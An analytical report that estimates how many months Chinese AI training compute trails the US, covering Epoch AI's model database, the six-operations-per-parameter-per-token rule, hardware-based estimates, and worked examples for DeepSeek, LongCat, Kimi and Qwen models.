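# How Far China Lags in AI Training Compute: Estimating and Dating the Gap from Model Databases

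## What a training-compute lag is and where the data come from

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as adding or multiplying two numbers, and FLOP/s is the rate at which a chip performs them. The largest training runs in the United States use considerably more compute than the largest in China. A training-compute lag expresses that difference as the number of months by which Chinese runs trail American ones.

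Estimates of the lag, whether published or worked out from public data, range from under one year to more than three. Both ends of that range can be derived from a single table. In mid-2025 Epoch AI, a research organisation that maintains a large public database of AI models, listed the models that it believed had taken at least 10^25 FLOP to train. The first at that scale was OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023. The first Chinese model on the list, Zhipu AI's GLM-4, came out in January 2024, a lag of ten months. But the largest run in the table, xAI's Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, used about 42 times as much compute as Huawei's Pangu Ultra, at 1.1 × 10^25. In January 2025 Epoch AI had estimated that the compute of leading Chinese models was growing 2.9-fold a year, and at that rate a 42-fold increase takes three and a half years.

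The largest Chinese model in the table is GLM-4-Plus (3.6 × 10^25 FLOP), but Epoch AI inferred its compute from test scores. Pangu Ultra is the more cautious choice because its developers published a comparison of its compute with that of other models. The same calculation with GLM-4-Plus gives a lag of 2.4 years.

The spread comes from both the choice of models and the definition of lag. The matched-level lag is the time between the first US model at a given compute level and the first Chinese model at that level, as with GPT-4 and GLM-4. The catch-up time is the projected time for the Chinese trend to reach the current level of the US (or non-Chinese) trend. Epoch AI put it at about two years in January 2025, or one and a half with a different trend line. The converted lag uses a yearly growth factor to convert the ratio between two amounts of compute into time, as with Grok-3 and Pangu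 Ultra.

Comparisons of model capabilities involve the same choice. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) separates a backward-looking gap from a forward-looking one. For Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, the backward-looking gap was 4.4 to 5.3 months. The forward-looking gap, the time the Chinese trend would need to match Anthropic's Mythos Preview, was 11 months. These are capability lags, which tend to be shorter than training-compute lags. Epoch AI finds that since 2023 Chinese models have trailed US capabilities by seven months on average, with a range of 4 to 14 months.

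### Parameters, tokens and the phases of training

A language model is a large mathematical function, and its parameters are the numbers inside it that training adjusts. The training data are text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During pre-training, the long first phase, the model predicts the next token throughout an enormous body of text, and the training software adjusts the parameters slightly after each batch to improve the predictions. All later training is called post-training. It includes further training on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, in which the software rewards good answers. Processing a token takes more operations in a model with more parameters, and those operations are repeated for every token, so compute grows with the number of both parameters and tokens.

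Mixture-of-experts models complicate this. They split much of the network into many smaller networks, called experts, and a router sends each token through only a few of them. Training compute depends on the active parameters, those the model uses for a given token. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card lists 2.8 trillion total parameters but only 104 billion active ones, since the router picks 16 of 896 experts for each token. Using the total would overstate the training compute by a factor of about 27. Large Chinese models often have this design, so the mistake matters when comparing countries.

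Compute is worth tracking partly because it is countable and has grown very steadily. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022) treats it as a measurable proxy for progress in the field, because earlier research tied models' capabilities to their scale. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the training compute of notable models has grown four to five times a year since 2010. Governments also use compute in regulation, and Rahman, Owen and You (2024), in *Tracking large-scale AI models*, pointed to the reporting thresholds in the EU AI Act and in the US executive order on AI then in force. Compute is also where China's handicap is plainest. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic alone spent over ten times more on compute in 2025 than the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

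That last comparison covers all of a company's computing. A training-compute figure covers only the final run that produced the released model, not the experiments that preceded it. To compare final runs with the whole research computing of MiniMax and Zhipu (now called Z.ai), Epoch AI took the final runs from its database but had to get the rest from the companies' financial disclosures.

### Epoch AI's database

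The database began as the dataset behind *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, which covered 123 milestone systems. By November 2026 Epoch AI had extended it to more than 3,700 models, the oldest from 1950. To be included, a model must have reliable documentation, contain a component that learns, and have actually been trained.

Epoch AI's staff find candidate models in literature reviews, conference proceedings, leaderboards, company announcements and news reports, and an automated Google search looks for new releases every week. Epoch AI aims to add major models within two weeks, but less prominent ones can take months, according to its *Inclusion* page. For the 2024 dataset of large models, Rahman and colleagues also checked the top performer on every Papers With Code benchmark with more than 100 submissions, went through models with at least a billion parameters on the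 repository Hugging Face, and ran searches in 15 languages other than English. Searches on Baidu, the Chinese search engine, for translated phrases such as "trillion parameter" turned up many large models they had not known about.

Each record combines bibliographic details, training details and notes on the evidence. The most important fields for measuring a lag are the publication date, the country of the developing organisation, the training compute, the method used to estimate that compute and a confidence grade. Epoch AI's *Records* page uses Meta's Llama 2 70B, an unusually well-documented model, as its example. The notes for that model include two compute estimates, 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP from reported chip-hours and 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP from parameters and tokens. Most records contain far less detail. Only 1,429 of 3,731 models (38%) have a compute figure, and only 63 have a value for utilisation,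 the share of a chip's theoretical peak that a run achieves. A lag calculated from the database therefore covers only the models whose compute Epoch AI could estimate.

The date field gives the date a model was published, announced or released, not when it was trained. If Epoch AI knows only the month, it enters the 15th, which makes little difference to a lag measured in months. If it knows only the year, it enters 1 July, which can shift a model's date by half a year.

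Epoch AI offers the data as four overlapping sets. The counts are those of November 2026.

| Set | Rule for membership | Models |
|---|---|---|
| All models | Meets the basic inclusion rules | 3,731 |
| Notable | Meets at least one notability criterion | 1,128 |
| Large-scale | At least 10^23 FLOP (the count includes models that only may reach it) | 521 |
| Frontier | Among the five largest by training compute at release | 138 |

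The large-scale threshold is fixed, and leading models passed it long ago. Grok-3 used about 4,600 times the threshold amount of compute. A count of large-scale models by country therefore indicates how many developers can afford a run costing some hundreds of thousands of dollars, not how far apart the leaders are.

### Notable models, and the Chinese models that were not

The notable set is the one that outsiders most often download, and its entry rules shape any comparison with China. Epoch AI marks a model as notable if it meets any one of these criteria:

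- more than 5,000 citations;
- a training cost above $1 million in 2023 dollars, or above 1% of the cost of the most expensive model to date, if that is higher;
- more than a million monthly users;
- state-of-the-art performance, normally on a recognised benchmark;
- historical significance of a comparable kind;
- a judgement by Epoch AI's staff that the model is as notable as the others.

The list of criteria has changed. Epoch AI's earlier site listed only high citation counts, improvement on the state of the art and historical significance. It had no cost criterion, so a model could be expensive and still not qualify. The citation threshold has also changed, and the database's main page still listed the older figure of 1,000 in November 2026.

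Epoch AI's January 2025 study used the full database rather than only the notable models because Chinese models "have been less likely to be notable historically". Epoch did not explain why, but its criteria suggest a reason. To qualify through a benchmark, a model has to be the best in the world at the task, and the benchmark needs 100 citations, ten submissions from at least three research groups, or a paper in a reputable peer-reviewed venue. A Chinese chatbot of 2022 or 2023 that came second to an American one, had its best results on Chinese-language tests and appeared in a press release would have met none of the older criteria, however much compute it took. If the notable set lacks the first Chinese model at some compute level, the matched-level lag is measured to a later model and comes out too long.

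The cost criterion partly fixes this, but only for expensive models. Llama 2 70B, at an estimated $1.1 million, is barely above the minimum. Because the threshold rises with the cost of the world's most expensive model, which is usually American, a Chinese training run that would have qualified on cost one year may not qualify the next.

### Is "frontier" the top five or the top ten?

Sources define frontier models as either the top 10 or the top 5 by training compute at release, and each number was correct at the time of writing. Epoch AI's main page used the top 10 in September 2025 and still did in July 2026. By 8 October 2026 it had changed to the top 5, and the field definitions of late November agree. The top 5 is therefore the current definition. Epoch AI's *Changelog* has a May 2025 entry about clarifying the frontier criterion, but the entry gives no number, so it doesn't help date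 the change more precisely.

Epoch AI's own studies also use different cut-offs. Its analysis of what drives compute growth used the top 10, while its study of the length of training runs used the top 5. The choice makes little difference to growth rates. When Epoch AI repeated the calculation in the first study with the top 5, 10 and 15, it found no statistically significant differences.

Models are ranked at release, so a model keeps its frontier label after bigger ones overtake it, and a year of rapid growth can add more than five frontier models. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a paper on AI and national power, rejects the frontier set partly on the mistaken ground that it could include at most ten models a year. The study of training runs counted 38 top-five language models released after 2020, well over five a year, even though it excluded every model without a known training time.

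The ranking is also worldwide, so a Chinese model gets the label only if it is among the five largest anywhere. The set can therefore omit the largest model in China, which makes the frontier download a poor basis for estimating a Chinese trend. In its January 2025 study, Epoch AI instead ranked Chinese and non-Chinese models separately and took a rolling top 10 from each group.

### Who reuses the data

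Much of what looks like independent evidence on the compute gap comes from this one database. Epoch AI lists the Stanford AI Index and the UK government among those who cite its research. The Index is an annual survey that regularly covers "notable models". Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) reports that industry produced nearly 90% of the notable models of 2024, and it counts 40 from the United States and 15 from China. *Quantifying the AI Gap* (2025) repeats that country count as evidence of the American edge in technical performance, where readers can no longer see that it depends on someone's definition of "notable".

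Charts from different publishers can also share one source. Our World in Data, a website that publishes charts on global problems, shows large-scale AI systems by country and credits Epoch AI for the data. The investment firm BOND then used those numbers in a slide about American and Chinese leadership, citing "Epoch AI via Our World In Data". Because all three publishers showed the same estimates, their agreement is not evidence that the estimates are right.

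Labels can also become inaccurate when data are reused. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* charts the shares of the United States, China and the rest of the world in "frontier" training compute, but it uses the notable-models file and divides multinational models equally among their countries. Poleg discloses this in his notes, but anyone who sees only the chart will take it for the frontier set. China's share of summed compute is also not a measure of lag, because it depends partly on how many models each country released and how many of them have compute estimates.

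One separate collection, *Trends in China's LLMs*, records the training compute and other features of 26 large Chinese models from 2020 to 2022. Because these models predate GPT-4, the study is useful only for checking the earliest lag figures.

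## Estimating compute when a lab publishes model size and training data

Several leading Chinese developers publish how many parameters a model uses for each token and how many tokens they trained it on, which together largely determine its training compute. Multiplying these two numbers by each other and then by six gives an estimate of pre-training compute that is usually within 10 or 20% of the true figure. Most large errors come from using the wrong parameter count, or from starting with chip-hours and guessing how fast the chips ran.

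### Six operations per parameter per token

A language model consists mostly of layers that multiply a list of numbers by a grid of parameters. A layer with N inputs and M outputs has N × M parameters. For each token, the layer multiplies each parameter by its input and adds the result to the total for its output, which takes about 2 × N × M operations, or two per parameter. Running a token through all the layers is called the forward pass, and it produces the model's prediction.

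In the backward pass, the training software works out how to change the parameters. It needs two results for each layer. One is how the error depends on the layer's parameters, so that it can adjust them. The other is how the error depends on the layer's inputs, so that it can continue the calculation in the layer before. Each takes about as many operations as the forward pass, which makes four per parameter. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* derives the ratio in this way. It leaves out the final step, changing the parameters, because developers do that only once per large batch of text. The total is

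Training compute ≈ (2 + 4) × parameters × tokens = 6 × parameters × tokens.

For a mixture-of-experts model, "parameters" means active parameters. "Tokens" means tokens processed, so text used twice in training counts twice. Some developers report multiply-adds instead of FLOP. Each multiply-add is two operations, so counting it as one FLOP gives half the true figure.

The alternative is to start from the hardware:

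Training compute = chip-hours × 3,600 × peak FLOP/s × utilisation.

Developers often publish the chip-hours, and manufacturers publish the peak speed. Few developers report the utilisation, and chips spend much of a training run waiting for data from memory or other chips. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which documents how its staff fill gaps in the database, gives 30–50% as the typical range for large runs. The older guide lists cases from 25% for OpenAI's GPT-3 to 56.5% for Google's LaMDA. Epoch AI prefers counting operations when it has enough information for both methods, because a hardware estimate usually depends on an assumed utilisation.

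### DeepSeek-V3 worked both ways

The Chinese company DeepSeek published enough about its model DeepSeek-V3 to test one method against the other. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and DeepSeek pre-trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The counting rule gives

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

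DeepSeek also reported 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips. The H800 is a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips, which Nvidia made to comply with US export rules. Its peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic is 989 TFLOP/s (trillion FLOP per second), so the hardware formula without the utilisation term gives

2.788 million × 3,600 × 989 trillion = 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP.

The two figures agree if the chips ran at 33% of their peak, which is within the normal range. If they had agreed only at 90% or 3%, at least one of DeepSeek's numbers would have been suspect.

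DeepSeek's later paper, *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), allows a closer check. It reports that each chip sustained 385 TFLOP/s during pre-training, or 38.9% of the 16-bit peak. Multiplied by the 2.664 million chip-hours of pre-training, that comes to 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP. The paper also reports that training took about 250 billion operations per token, which gives the same total over 14.8 trillion tokens. The counting rule allows only 222 billion operations per token, about 11% too few for this model, because it omits the operations in attention, the part of the model that relates tokens to one another.

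All these figures come from DeepSeek, so they are not independent evidence, but they are hard to fake consistently. The 2025 paper also reports a speed of 272.8 billion tokens a day on 2,048 chips. At that speed, 14.8 trillion tokens take 54 days, or 2.67 million chip-hours, which matches the total published five months earlier. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1*, written in January 2025 when many people suspected DeepSeek of understating its costs, also found the reported hours consistent with the model's design and, if anything, high.

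### The wrong peak

The hardware method can go badly wrong for DeepSeek-V3, even when someone follows the usual instructions. Those instructions are to find out which number format the developer used and look up the chip's peak speed for that format. DeepSeek ran most of its matrix multiplications in FP8, an 8-bit format that in theory doubles the chip's speed compared with 16-bit arithmetic. The peak is then about 1,978 TFLOP/s. At an ordinary-looking utilisation of 40%, the estimate becomes

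2.788 million × 3,600 × 1,978 trillion × 0.4 = 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP.

This is 2.4 times the counted figure. Epoch AI estimated that training compute for leading Chinese models grew 2.9-fold a year. At that rate, an error of this size would shorten a lag calculated from the compute gap by about ten months.

The 8-bit peak is correct, but 40% utilisation is far too high to pair with it. An 8-bit format speeds up multiplications but does much less to reduce the time chips spend exchanging data. DeepSeek also kept attention and several other operations in higher precision. Useful work per second therefore rises by less than the peak does, so utilisation is lower when measured against the 8-bit peak. Assuming 40% of the 16-bit peak would have given 4.0 × 10^24 FLOP, only about 20% too high.

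Analysts have calculated very different utilisations for this training run, depending on which peak throughput they used and which operations they counted. The rows below cover only pre-training.

| Peak speed per H800 | Operations counted | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| 989 TFLOP/s (16-bit) | Parameters and all of attention | 44% |
| 989 TFLOP/s (16-bit) | Parameters and the half of attention that the model needs | 39% |
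| 989 TFLOP/s (16-bit) | Parameters only | 35% |
| 1,500 TFLOP/s (8-bit, slower version of the chip) | Parameters only | 23% |
| 1,700 TFLOP/s (8-bit, less the share reserved for communication) | Parameters only | 20% |
| 1,978 TFLOP/s (8-bit) | Parameters only | 17% |

Zhao and colleagues reported the first two values. The 23% is from Epoch AI, which had assumed that DeepSeek used the PCIe version of the H800, a plug-in card. DeepSeek's engineers later specified the faster SXM version. The 20% is from a personal blog post, *DeepSeek V3 & R1 Demystified*, which reduced the peak because DeepSeek had set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units for communication. These differences don't change the number of operations in the run, but anyone who applies one model's utilisation to another has to use the same kind of peak and count the same operations.

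Utilisation can also fall outside the normal range of 30–50%, even when it is measured against 16-bit peaks. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports utilisation of 21% for pre-training on Nvidia's newer B300 chips, or 18% including the slow periods after restarts. An analyst who had only the chip-hours and assumed 40% would have estimated about twice the true compute.

Manufacturers' data sheets often list a higher peak performance figure that applies only if many of the parameters are zero. Epoch AI advises against using that figure for training, where it is not relevant.

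Epoch AI counts an 8-bit operation as one FLOP, the same as a 16-bit or 32-bit one. A developer that switches to 8-bit arithmetic can therefore perform more FLOP with the same chips, and a compute gap measured in FLOP can narrow even if neither side's chip count changes.

### DeepSeek-V4-Pro and LongCat-2.0

By 2026 the largest Chinese models with published sizes and token counts used about three times as much compute as DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek's own successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active. The abstract of *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives the training data as "more than 32T" tokens, which leads to 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP. The introduction has the exact figure for the Pro model, 33 trillion, and with that the result is

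6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion = 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

The difference is only 3%, but it shows a general problem with abstracts and press releases. An estimate based on a "more than" figure is only a minimum, and the exact number may appear a few pages later.

LongCat-2.0 comes from Meituan, a Chinese company best known for food delivery. The model card, Meituan's *LongCat-2.0*, gives 1.6 trillion total parameters, about 48 billion active ones and more than 35 trillion tokens:

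6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion = 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP.

The active count is an average here because the number of parameters used varies by token, from 33 to 56 billion according to i-SCOOP's *LongCat 2.0 by Meituan pushes trillion parameter models onto Chinese chips*. The *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar design in the model's predecessor, where some experts perform no computation, so tokens routed to them use fewer parameters. The average is the right number for a compute estimate because training compute is the total for all tokens. Using the top of the range would make LongCat-2.0's estimate 17% too high.

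Other models have more than one active parameter count for different reasons. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) lists "8B/16B" activated parameters for the newer DeepSeek model. Choosing one without knowing how they differ could make the compute estimate wrong by a factor of two.

The estimate for LongCat-2.0 is above 10^25 FLOP, the level Epoch AI used for its 2025 list of large models, and the estimate for DeepSeek-V4-Pro is slightly below it. But DeepSeek-V4-Pro may also have passed that level. If attention added as much to its compute as it did to DeepSeek-V3's, the total would be about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. When a model is this close to the threshold, its compute has to be counted in more detail, or the matched-level lag has to be given both with and without it.

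**Checking LongCat-2.0 against its hardware.** Meituan trained LongCat-2.0 on what it calls "AI ASIC superpods", large groups of connected chips designed for AI. The model card gives the training time only as "millions of accelerator-days". An outside estimate is 1.7 million, which would take 34 days on the cluster of 50,000 Chinese accelerators that i-SCOOP describes. Dividing 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP by 1.7 million accelerator-days gives an average of 69 TFLOP/s per accelerator. The same calculation gives 343 TFLOP/s for DeepSeek's H800s, five times as much.

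That speed is plausible for a slower chip, or for a faster one that was idle much of the time. A utilisation of 30–50% would imply a peak of roughly 140 to 230 TFLOP/s, and the 18–21% of the Beam run would imply 330 to 380. We cannot choose between these without knowing the chip, so the check only weakly supports the estimate. "Millions" could also mean three or five million accelerator-days, which would make the average speed 39 or 23 TFLOP/s.

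The check is much better at catching a large mistake. Suppose that someone used LongCat-2.0's total parameters instead of its active ones. The estimate would be

6 × 1.6 trillion × 35 trillion = 3.4 × 10^26 FLOP,

which is 33 times too high. Completing that in 1.7 million accelerator-days would take 2,290 TFLOP/s from every accelerator without a pause. This exceeds even the 16-bit peak of a B300, which the *Beam Model Technical Report* puts at 2,250 TFLOP/s.

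Overestimating LongCat-2.0's training compute 33-fold would make it appear nearly level with Grok-3, which took about 46 times as much compute as LongCat-2.0. If training compute grows 2.9-fold a year, this error would shorten the estimated lag by 3.3 years.

LongCat-2.0's total parameter count is a misleading guide to its training compute, partly because about 135 billion of the parameters are in tables that store lists of numbers for short sequences of tokens. The model looks up an entry instead of multiplying by the whole table, so these parameters take up memory but add almost nothing to the operation count.

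### Finding the active parameters in a model's design

If a developer releases a model without stating its active parameters, an analyst can add them up from the dimensions of its layers. DeepSeek-V3 is a good example because its active parameter count is known. *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025) lists the parameters of each layer. Attention has 187 million in every layer. In three of the 61 layers, the rest is an ordinary network with 396 million parameters. In the other 58, it is a set of 257 experts with 44 million each. Nine experts are active for each token, one that processes every token and eight that the router picks, and together they also have 396 million parameters. Every layer therefore has about 583 million active parameters.

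DeepSeek-V3's 61 layers use 35.6 billion parameters per token. The final step, which predicts the next token, adds 0.9 billion, and the routers add 0.1 billion, for a total of 36.6 billion, which DeepSeek rounds to 37 billion. The table that turns incoming tokens into numbers has another 0.9 billion parameters, but the model only looks them up, so they do not belong in the compute calculation. Developers differ on whether to include them in the published figure. Including them would raise the estimate for DeepSeek-V3 by 2.5%.

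### What the rule leaves out of pre-training

Within pre-training, most of the compute that the rule leaves out is usually in attention. The rule covers the parts of attention that use parameters, but attention also multiplies the numbers that represent one token by those that represent another. The compute this takes depends on how many tokens the model processes together.

The missing amount can be calculated for DeepSeek-V3. Epoch AI gives the number of these operations per token and layer in a forward pass as 2 × heads × sequence length × (key size + output size). Heads are parallel copies of the attention step, and the two sizes are the lengths of the lists of numbers that each head works with. DeepSeek-V3 has 128 heads, a key size of 192 and an output size of 128, and DeepSeek trained it on sequences of 4,096 tokens. That makes 0.34 billion operations per layer and 20 billion across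 all 61 layers. Only half are necessary, because the model relates each token only to earlier ones. Including the backward pass triples the remaining 10 billion to about 31 billion. Adding 6 × 36.6 billion = 220 billion for the parameters gives 251 billion operations per token, almost exactly DeepSeek's own figure of 250 billion.

Attention was 12% of DeepSeek-V3's compute. It was about 2% in the Beam run, partly because the developers kept the model from relating tokens from different documents in the same sequence, which DeepSeek did not do. Leaving out attention, as the rule does, would change a converted lag for DeepSeek-V3 by about six weeks at 2.9-fold growth a year.

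The omitted attention compute grows with the length of the text. At 32,000 tokens, attention in DeepSeek-V3 would take 245 billion operations per token, more than the operations for all the parameters together, and at 128,000 it would take four times as many. DeepSeek trained the model at these lengths only briefly. The two long-text phases covered about 126 billion tokens, or 0.9% of the number in pre-training, but used 4.3% of the total chip-hours.

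The correction for attention could matter more for newer models. Meituan trained LongCat-2.0 on "hundreds of billions" of tokens in sequences of up to a million tokens. If its attention worked like DeepSeek-V3's, 300 billion tokens in million-token sequences would add 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, almost a quarter of the estimate for the whole model. The true addition is probably far smaller, because LongCat-2.0 uses sparse attention, which skips most pairs of tokens. DeepSeek-V4 also compresses the text it attends to. When generating text at a million tokens, DeepSeek-V4-Pro needs only 27% of the operations per token that an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2, needs. This doesn't give us a figure for training, but it suggests that the correction will not grow in proportion to the length of the text.

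A smaller omission is multi-token prediction. DeepSeek trained V3 to predict the next two tokens instead of one, using an extra layer that can be removed after training. Based on the dimensions in the technical report, this layer adds about 1.6 billion active parameters, or 4%, that the 37 billion figure excludes. DeepSeek-V4 has the same feature, and LongCat-2.0 has a version that predicts three further tokens.

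Routing, by contrast, hardly affects the number of operations. DeepSeek-V3's routers have 106 million parameters in total, 0.3% of the active parameters. But routing can take a lot of time, because the experts are on different chips and every token has to travel between them. Epoch AI calculated that sending tokens to their experts over the slower of the cluster's two networks could have taken 11 days of the 55-day run, counting only one direction and only the forward pass. DeepSeek avoided most of this delay by computing and communicating at the same time and by limiting how many machines a token could visit. Because this communication can lower utilisation in mixture-of-experts models, it is another reason to count operations when the data allow it.

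To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results and compute them again during the backward pass. The counting rule deliberately excludes these repeated operations, as do the Beam developers in their utilisation figure. The rule counts the operations that the model's design requires, which can be fewer than the chips performed.

### Post-training, synthetic data and teacher models

The calculations for all three models cover only pre-training. Leaving out post-training makes almost no difference for DeepSeek-V3, where it took 5,000 of 2.788 million chip-hours, or 0.2%. The share can be larger for models that learn to reason through reinforcement learning, and the rule then has to include the compute used to generate the answers the model learns from. Generating text takes two operations per active parameter per token, in addition to the operations for training.

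The estimate for DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek built from DeepSeek-V3, shows how uncertain such figures are. In January 2025, Epoch AI estimated the compute used in the first round of reinforcement learning. It assumed 8,000 training steps with 1,024 questions each, 64 answers to every question and 4,000 tokens per answer, or about 2 trillion tokens. It counted eight operations per active parameter per token, with four for the backward pass and four for generating the text, because attention roughly doubles the usual two. The result was 6.1 × 10^23 FLOP, almost a fifth of the compute used to pre-train DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek had not stated the numbers of questions and answers for this model, so Epoch AI took them from an earlier DeepSeek paper and called them the largest source of uncertainty.

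The estimate was probably several times too high. DeepSeek later put the cost of training R1 at $294,000 and described a run of 80 hours on 512 H800s, as reported in TechSpot's *In rare disclosure, DeepSeek claims R1 model training cost just $294K*. At the price of $2 per chip-hour that DeepSeek used for DeepSeek-V3, $294,000 buys 147,000 chip-hours. The 80-hour run used only about 41,000 of them, so the cost presumably includes other stages. If the chips did useful work at the same rate as in pre-training, 147,000 chip-hours would be about 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP, or 6% of DeepSeek-V3's compute.

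For DeepSeek-V4, DeepSeek first trained a separate specialist model for each field, such as mathematics or coding, using chosen examples and then reinforcement learning. It then trained a single model to imitate the specialists. The figure of 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP includes neither stage. It is debatable whether the specialists' compute should count toward the final run, because they are separate models but DeepSeek-V4-Pro's training depended on them.

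The same question arises whenever a developer trains a model on text from another model. DeepSeek-V3 learned some of its reasoning from a model in the DeepSeek-R1 series, and the estimate of 3.3 × 10^24 operations includes none of that teacher's compute. Generating text takes two operations per active parameter per token, while training on it takes six. So even if a teacher of the same size had written all of a model's training data, counting the generation would raise the total by only a third, ignoring attention and discarded text. The teacher's own training could add much more, but counting it in full for every model that learns from it would count the same operations several times.

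Epoch AI records fine-tuning compute in a separate column. It treats a phase as fine-tuning if the developers call it that, or if they clearly start from a pre-trained model and train it further in a distinct phase. Reinforcement learning after pre-training would normally meet that description. The main compute column includes the pre-training of any base model that a developer builds on, even if another company trained it. A Chinese developer that fine-tunes a large American open model could therefore appear in the data with a figure for compute that was mostly used in the United States.

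Comparing complete final runs requires both columns, but the second is blank for any model whose developer disclosed too little about its post-training. Comparing the main column alone will understate the gap if US developers spend a larger share of their compute on reinforcement learning than Chinese developers do, and overstate it if they spend a smaller share.

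## Estimating compute when a lab discloses little

The counting rule needs a model's active parameters and training tokens. Labs disclose only one of these numbers for several of the largest Chinese models, and neither for some. There are four ways to estimate the compute anyway, listed here from strongest to weakest.

| Method | What it needs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Fill one missing number by analogy | The other number, and similar models that have both | The developer did something unusual |
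| Multiply chips by training time | Type and number of chips, and length of the run, from reports or leaks | Wrong chip, wrong utilisation or unreported downtime |
| Benchmark imputation | Test scores, and other models with known compute | The scores are high for some reason other than compute |
| Hardware ceiling | The size of the developer's chip fleet | It gives only a maximum, and the fleet may be larger than anyone knows |

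The order is a rule of thumb. A well-sourced chip count can be better than a poor analogy.

### Kimi K3 and its missing token count

Moonshot AI has published Kimi K3's active parameters (104 billion) but not the size of its training data. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, filled the gap with the 35 trillion tokens that Meituan reported for LongCat-2.0. The counting rule then gives

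6 × 104 billion × 35 trillion = 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

The published estimate is 2.4 × 10^25, which is 10% higher and doesn't follow from those inputs. K3 would have needed about 38 trillion tokens to reach it. The difference doesn't appear to be an allowance for attention, since Cunningham describes the formula as excluding it. K3 also does less attention computation than most models. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), which took the layout from K3's released configuration, counts 93 layers, of which 24 use full attention and 69 use a kind that needs less compute. At growth of 2.9-fold a year, the discrepancy changes the converted lag by only about a month, but anyone who reuses the estimate should recalculate it.

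The choice of token count matters much more.

| Assumed tokens | Reason | Pre-training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 15.5 trillion | Same as Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 | 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 20 trillion | Low assumption | 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 35 trillion | Same as LongCat-2.0 | 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 50 trillion | Same number per active parameter as Kimi K2 | 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP |

*Kimi K2* (2025), the model's technical report, lists 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion training tokens. These figures are consistent with either end of the table, depending on whether Moonshot AI kept the amount of data constant or increased it in proportion to model size. The intermediate model, Kimi K2.5, doesn't settle this. It trained on about 15 trillion tokens of text and images, according to *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence*. But K2.5 has the same size and design as K2, so Moonshot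 AI may have continued K2's training instead of starting again, which would bring the total to about 30 trillion tokens.

Token counts for other developers' models fall near the middle of the table. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on 33 trillion tokens, LongCat-2.0 on more than 35 trillion and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max on 36 trillion. I would therefore assume 35 trillion, with a range of 20 to 50 trillion. When the compute gap is converted to a time lag, the two ends of that range give results ten months apart.

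This uncertainty matters more for some comparisons than for others. K3 passes 10^25 FLOP if it trained on more than 16 trillion tokens, so it is fairly safe to place it above that level. To reach the 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4, it needs about 34 trillion tokens, which is almost exactly the central assumption, so K3 could easily have used either more or less compute than GPT-4.

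None of this includes post-training. GenAI Assembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* describes nine teacher models, one for each combination of three fields and three levels of reasoning effort, which Moonshot AI distilled into a single model. It also reports that training and evaluation used 51.2 million sandboxes, the isolated environments in which the model practises tasks. We can't convert that count into FLOP without knowing how many tokens were generated in the sandboxes.

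Moonshot AI released a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, through its API on 23 October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November (Willison, 2026). The announcement did not supply the data missing for K3. A new version number also does not imply a new pre-training run. DeepSeek's July update to V4-Flash, for example, kept the size and architecture and improved the model through post-training alone. Without evidence of new pre-training, K3.1 Pro should not count as a new data point in a compute trend.

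### Qwen-Max and GLM-5.2

Alibaba Cloud says Qwen3-Max has more than a trillion parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, but not how many parameters are active per token. In other large Chinese models, the active share ranges from 3% (LongCat-2.0) to 9% (Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B, whose name gives the total and active parameters in billions). For a trillion-parameter model, that means 30 to 94 billion active parameters, so the compute estimate spans a threefold range. The upper half is more likely because Alibaba's older model is more closely related to Qwen3-Max.

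Qwen3.8-Max has 2.4 trillion parameters. Several outlets have reported that 95 billion of them are active, but noze's *Qwen3.8-Max* notes that Alibaba had not disclosed that figure and treats it as a third-party estimate. Alibaba has since released the weights, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, so anyone can now replace the estimate with a count based on the layers' parameters. The weights don't reveal the number of training tokens.

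GLM-5.2, from Z.ai, has 753 billion parameters, of which Willison lists 40 billion as active. Its compute estimate below uses the same token range as K3's.

| Model | Active parameters | Tokens | Pre-training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 30–94 billion (analogy) | 36 trillion | 0.6–2.0 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 95 billion (unconfirmed) | 20–50 trillion (analogy) | 1.1–2.9 × 10^25 FLOP |
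| GLM-5.2 | 40 billion | 20–50 trillion (analogy) | 0.5–1.2 × 10^25 FLOP |

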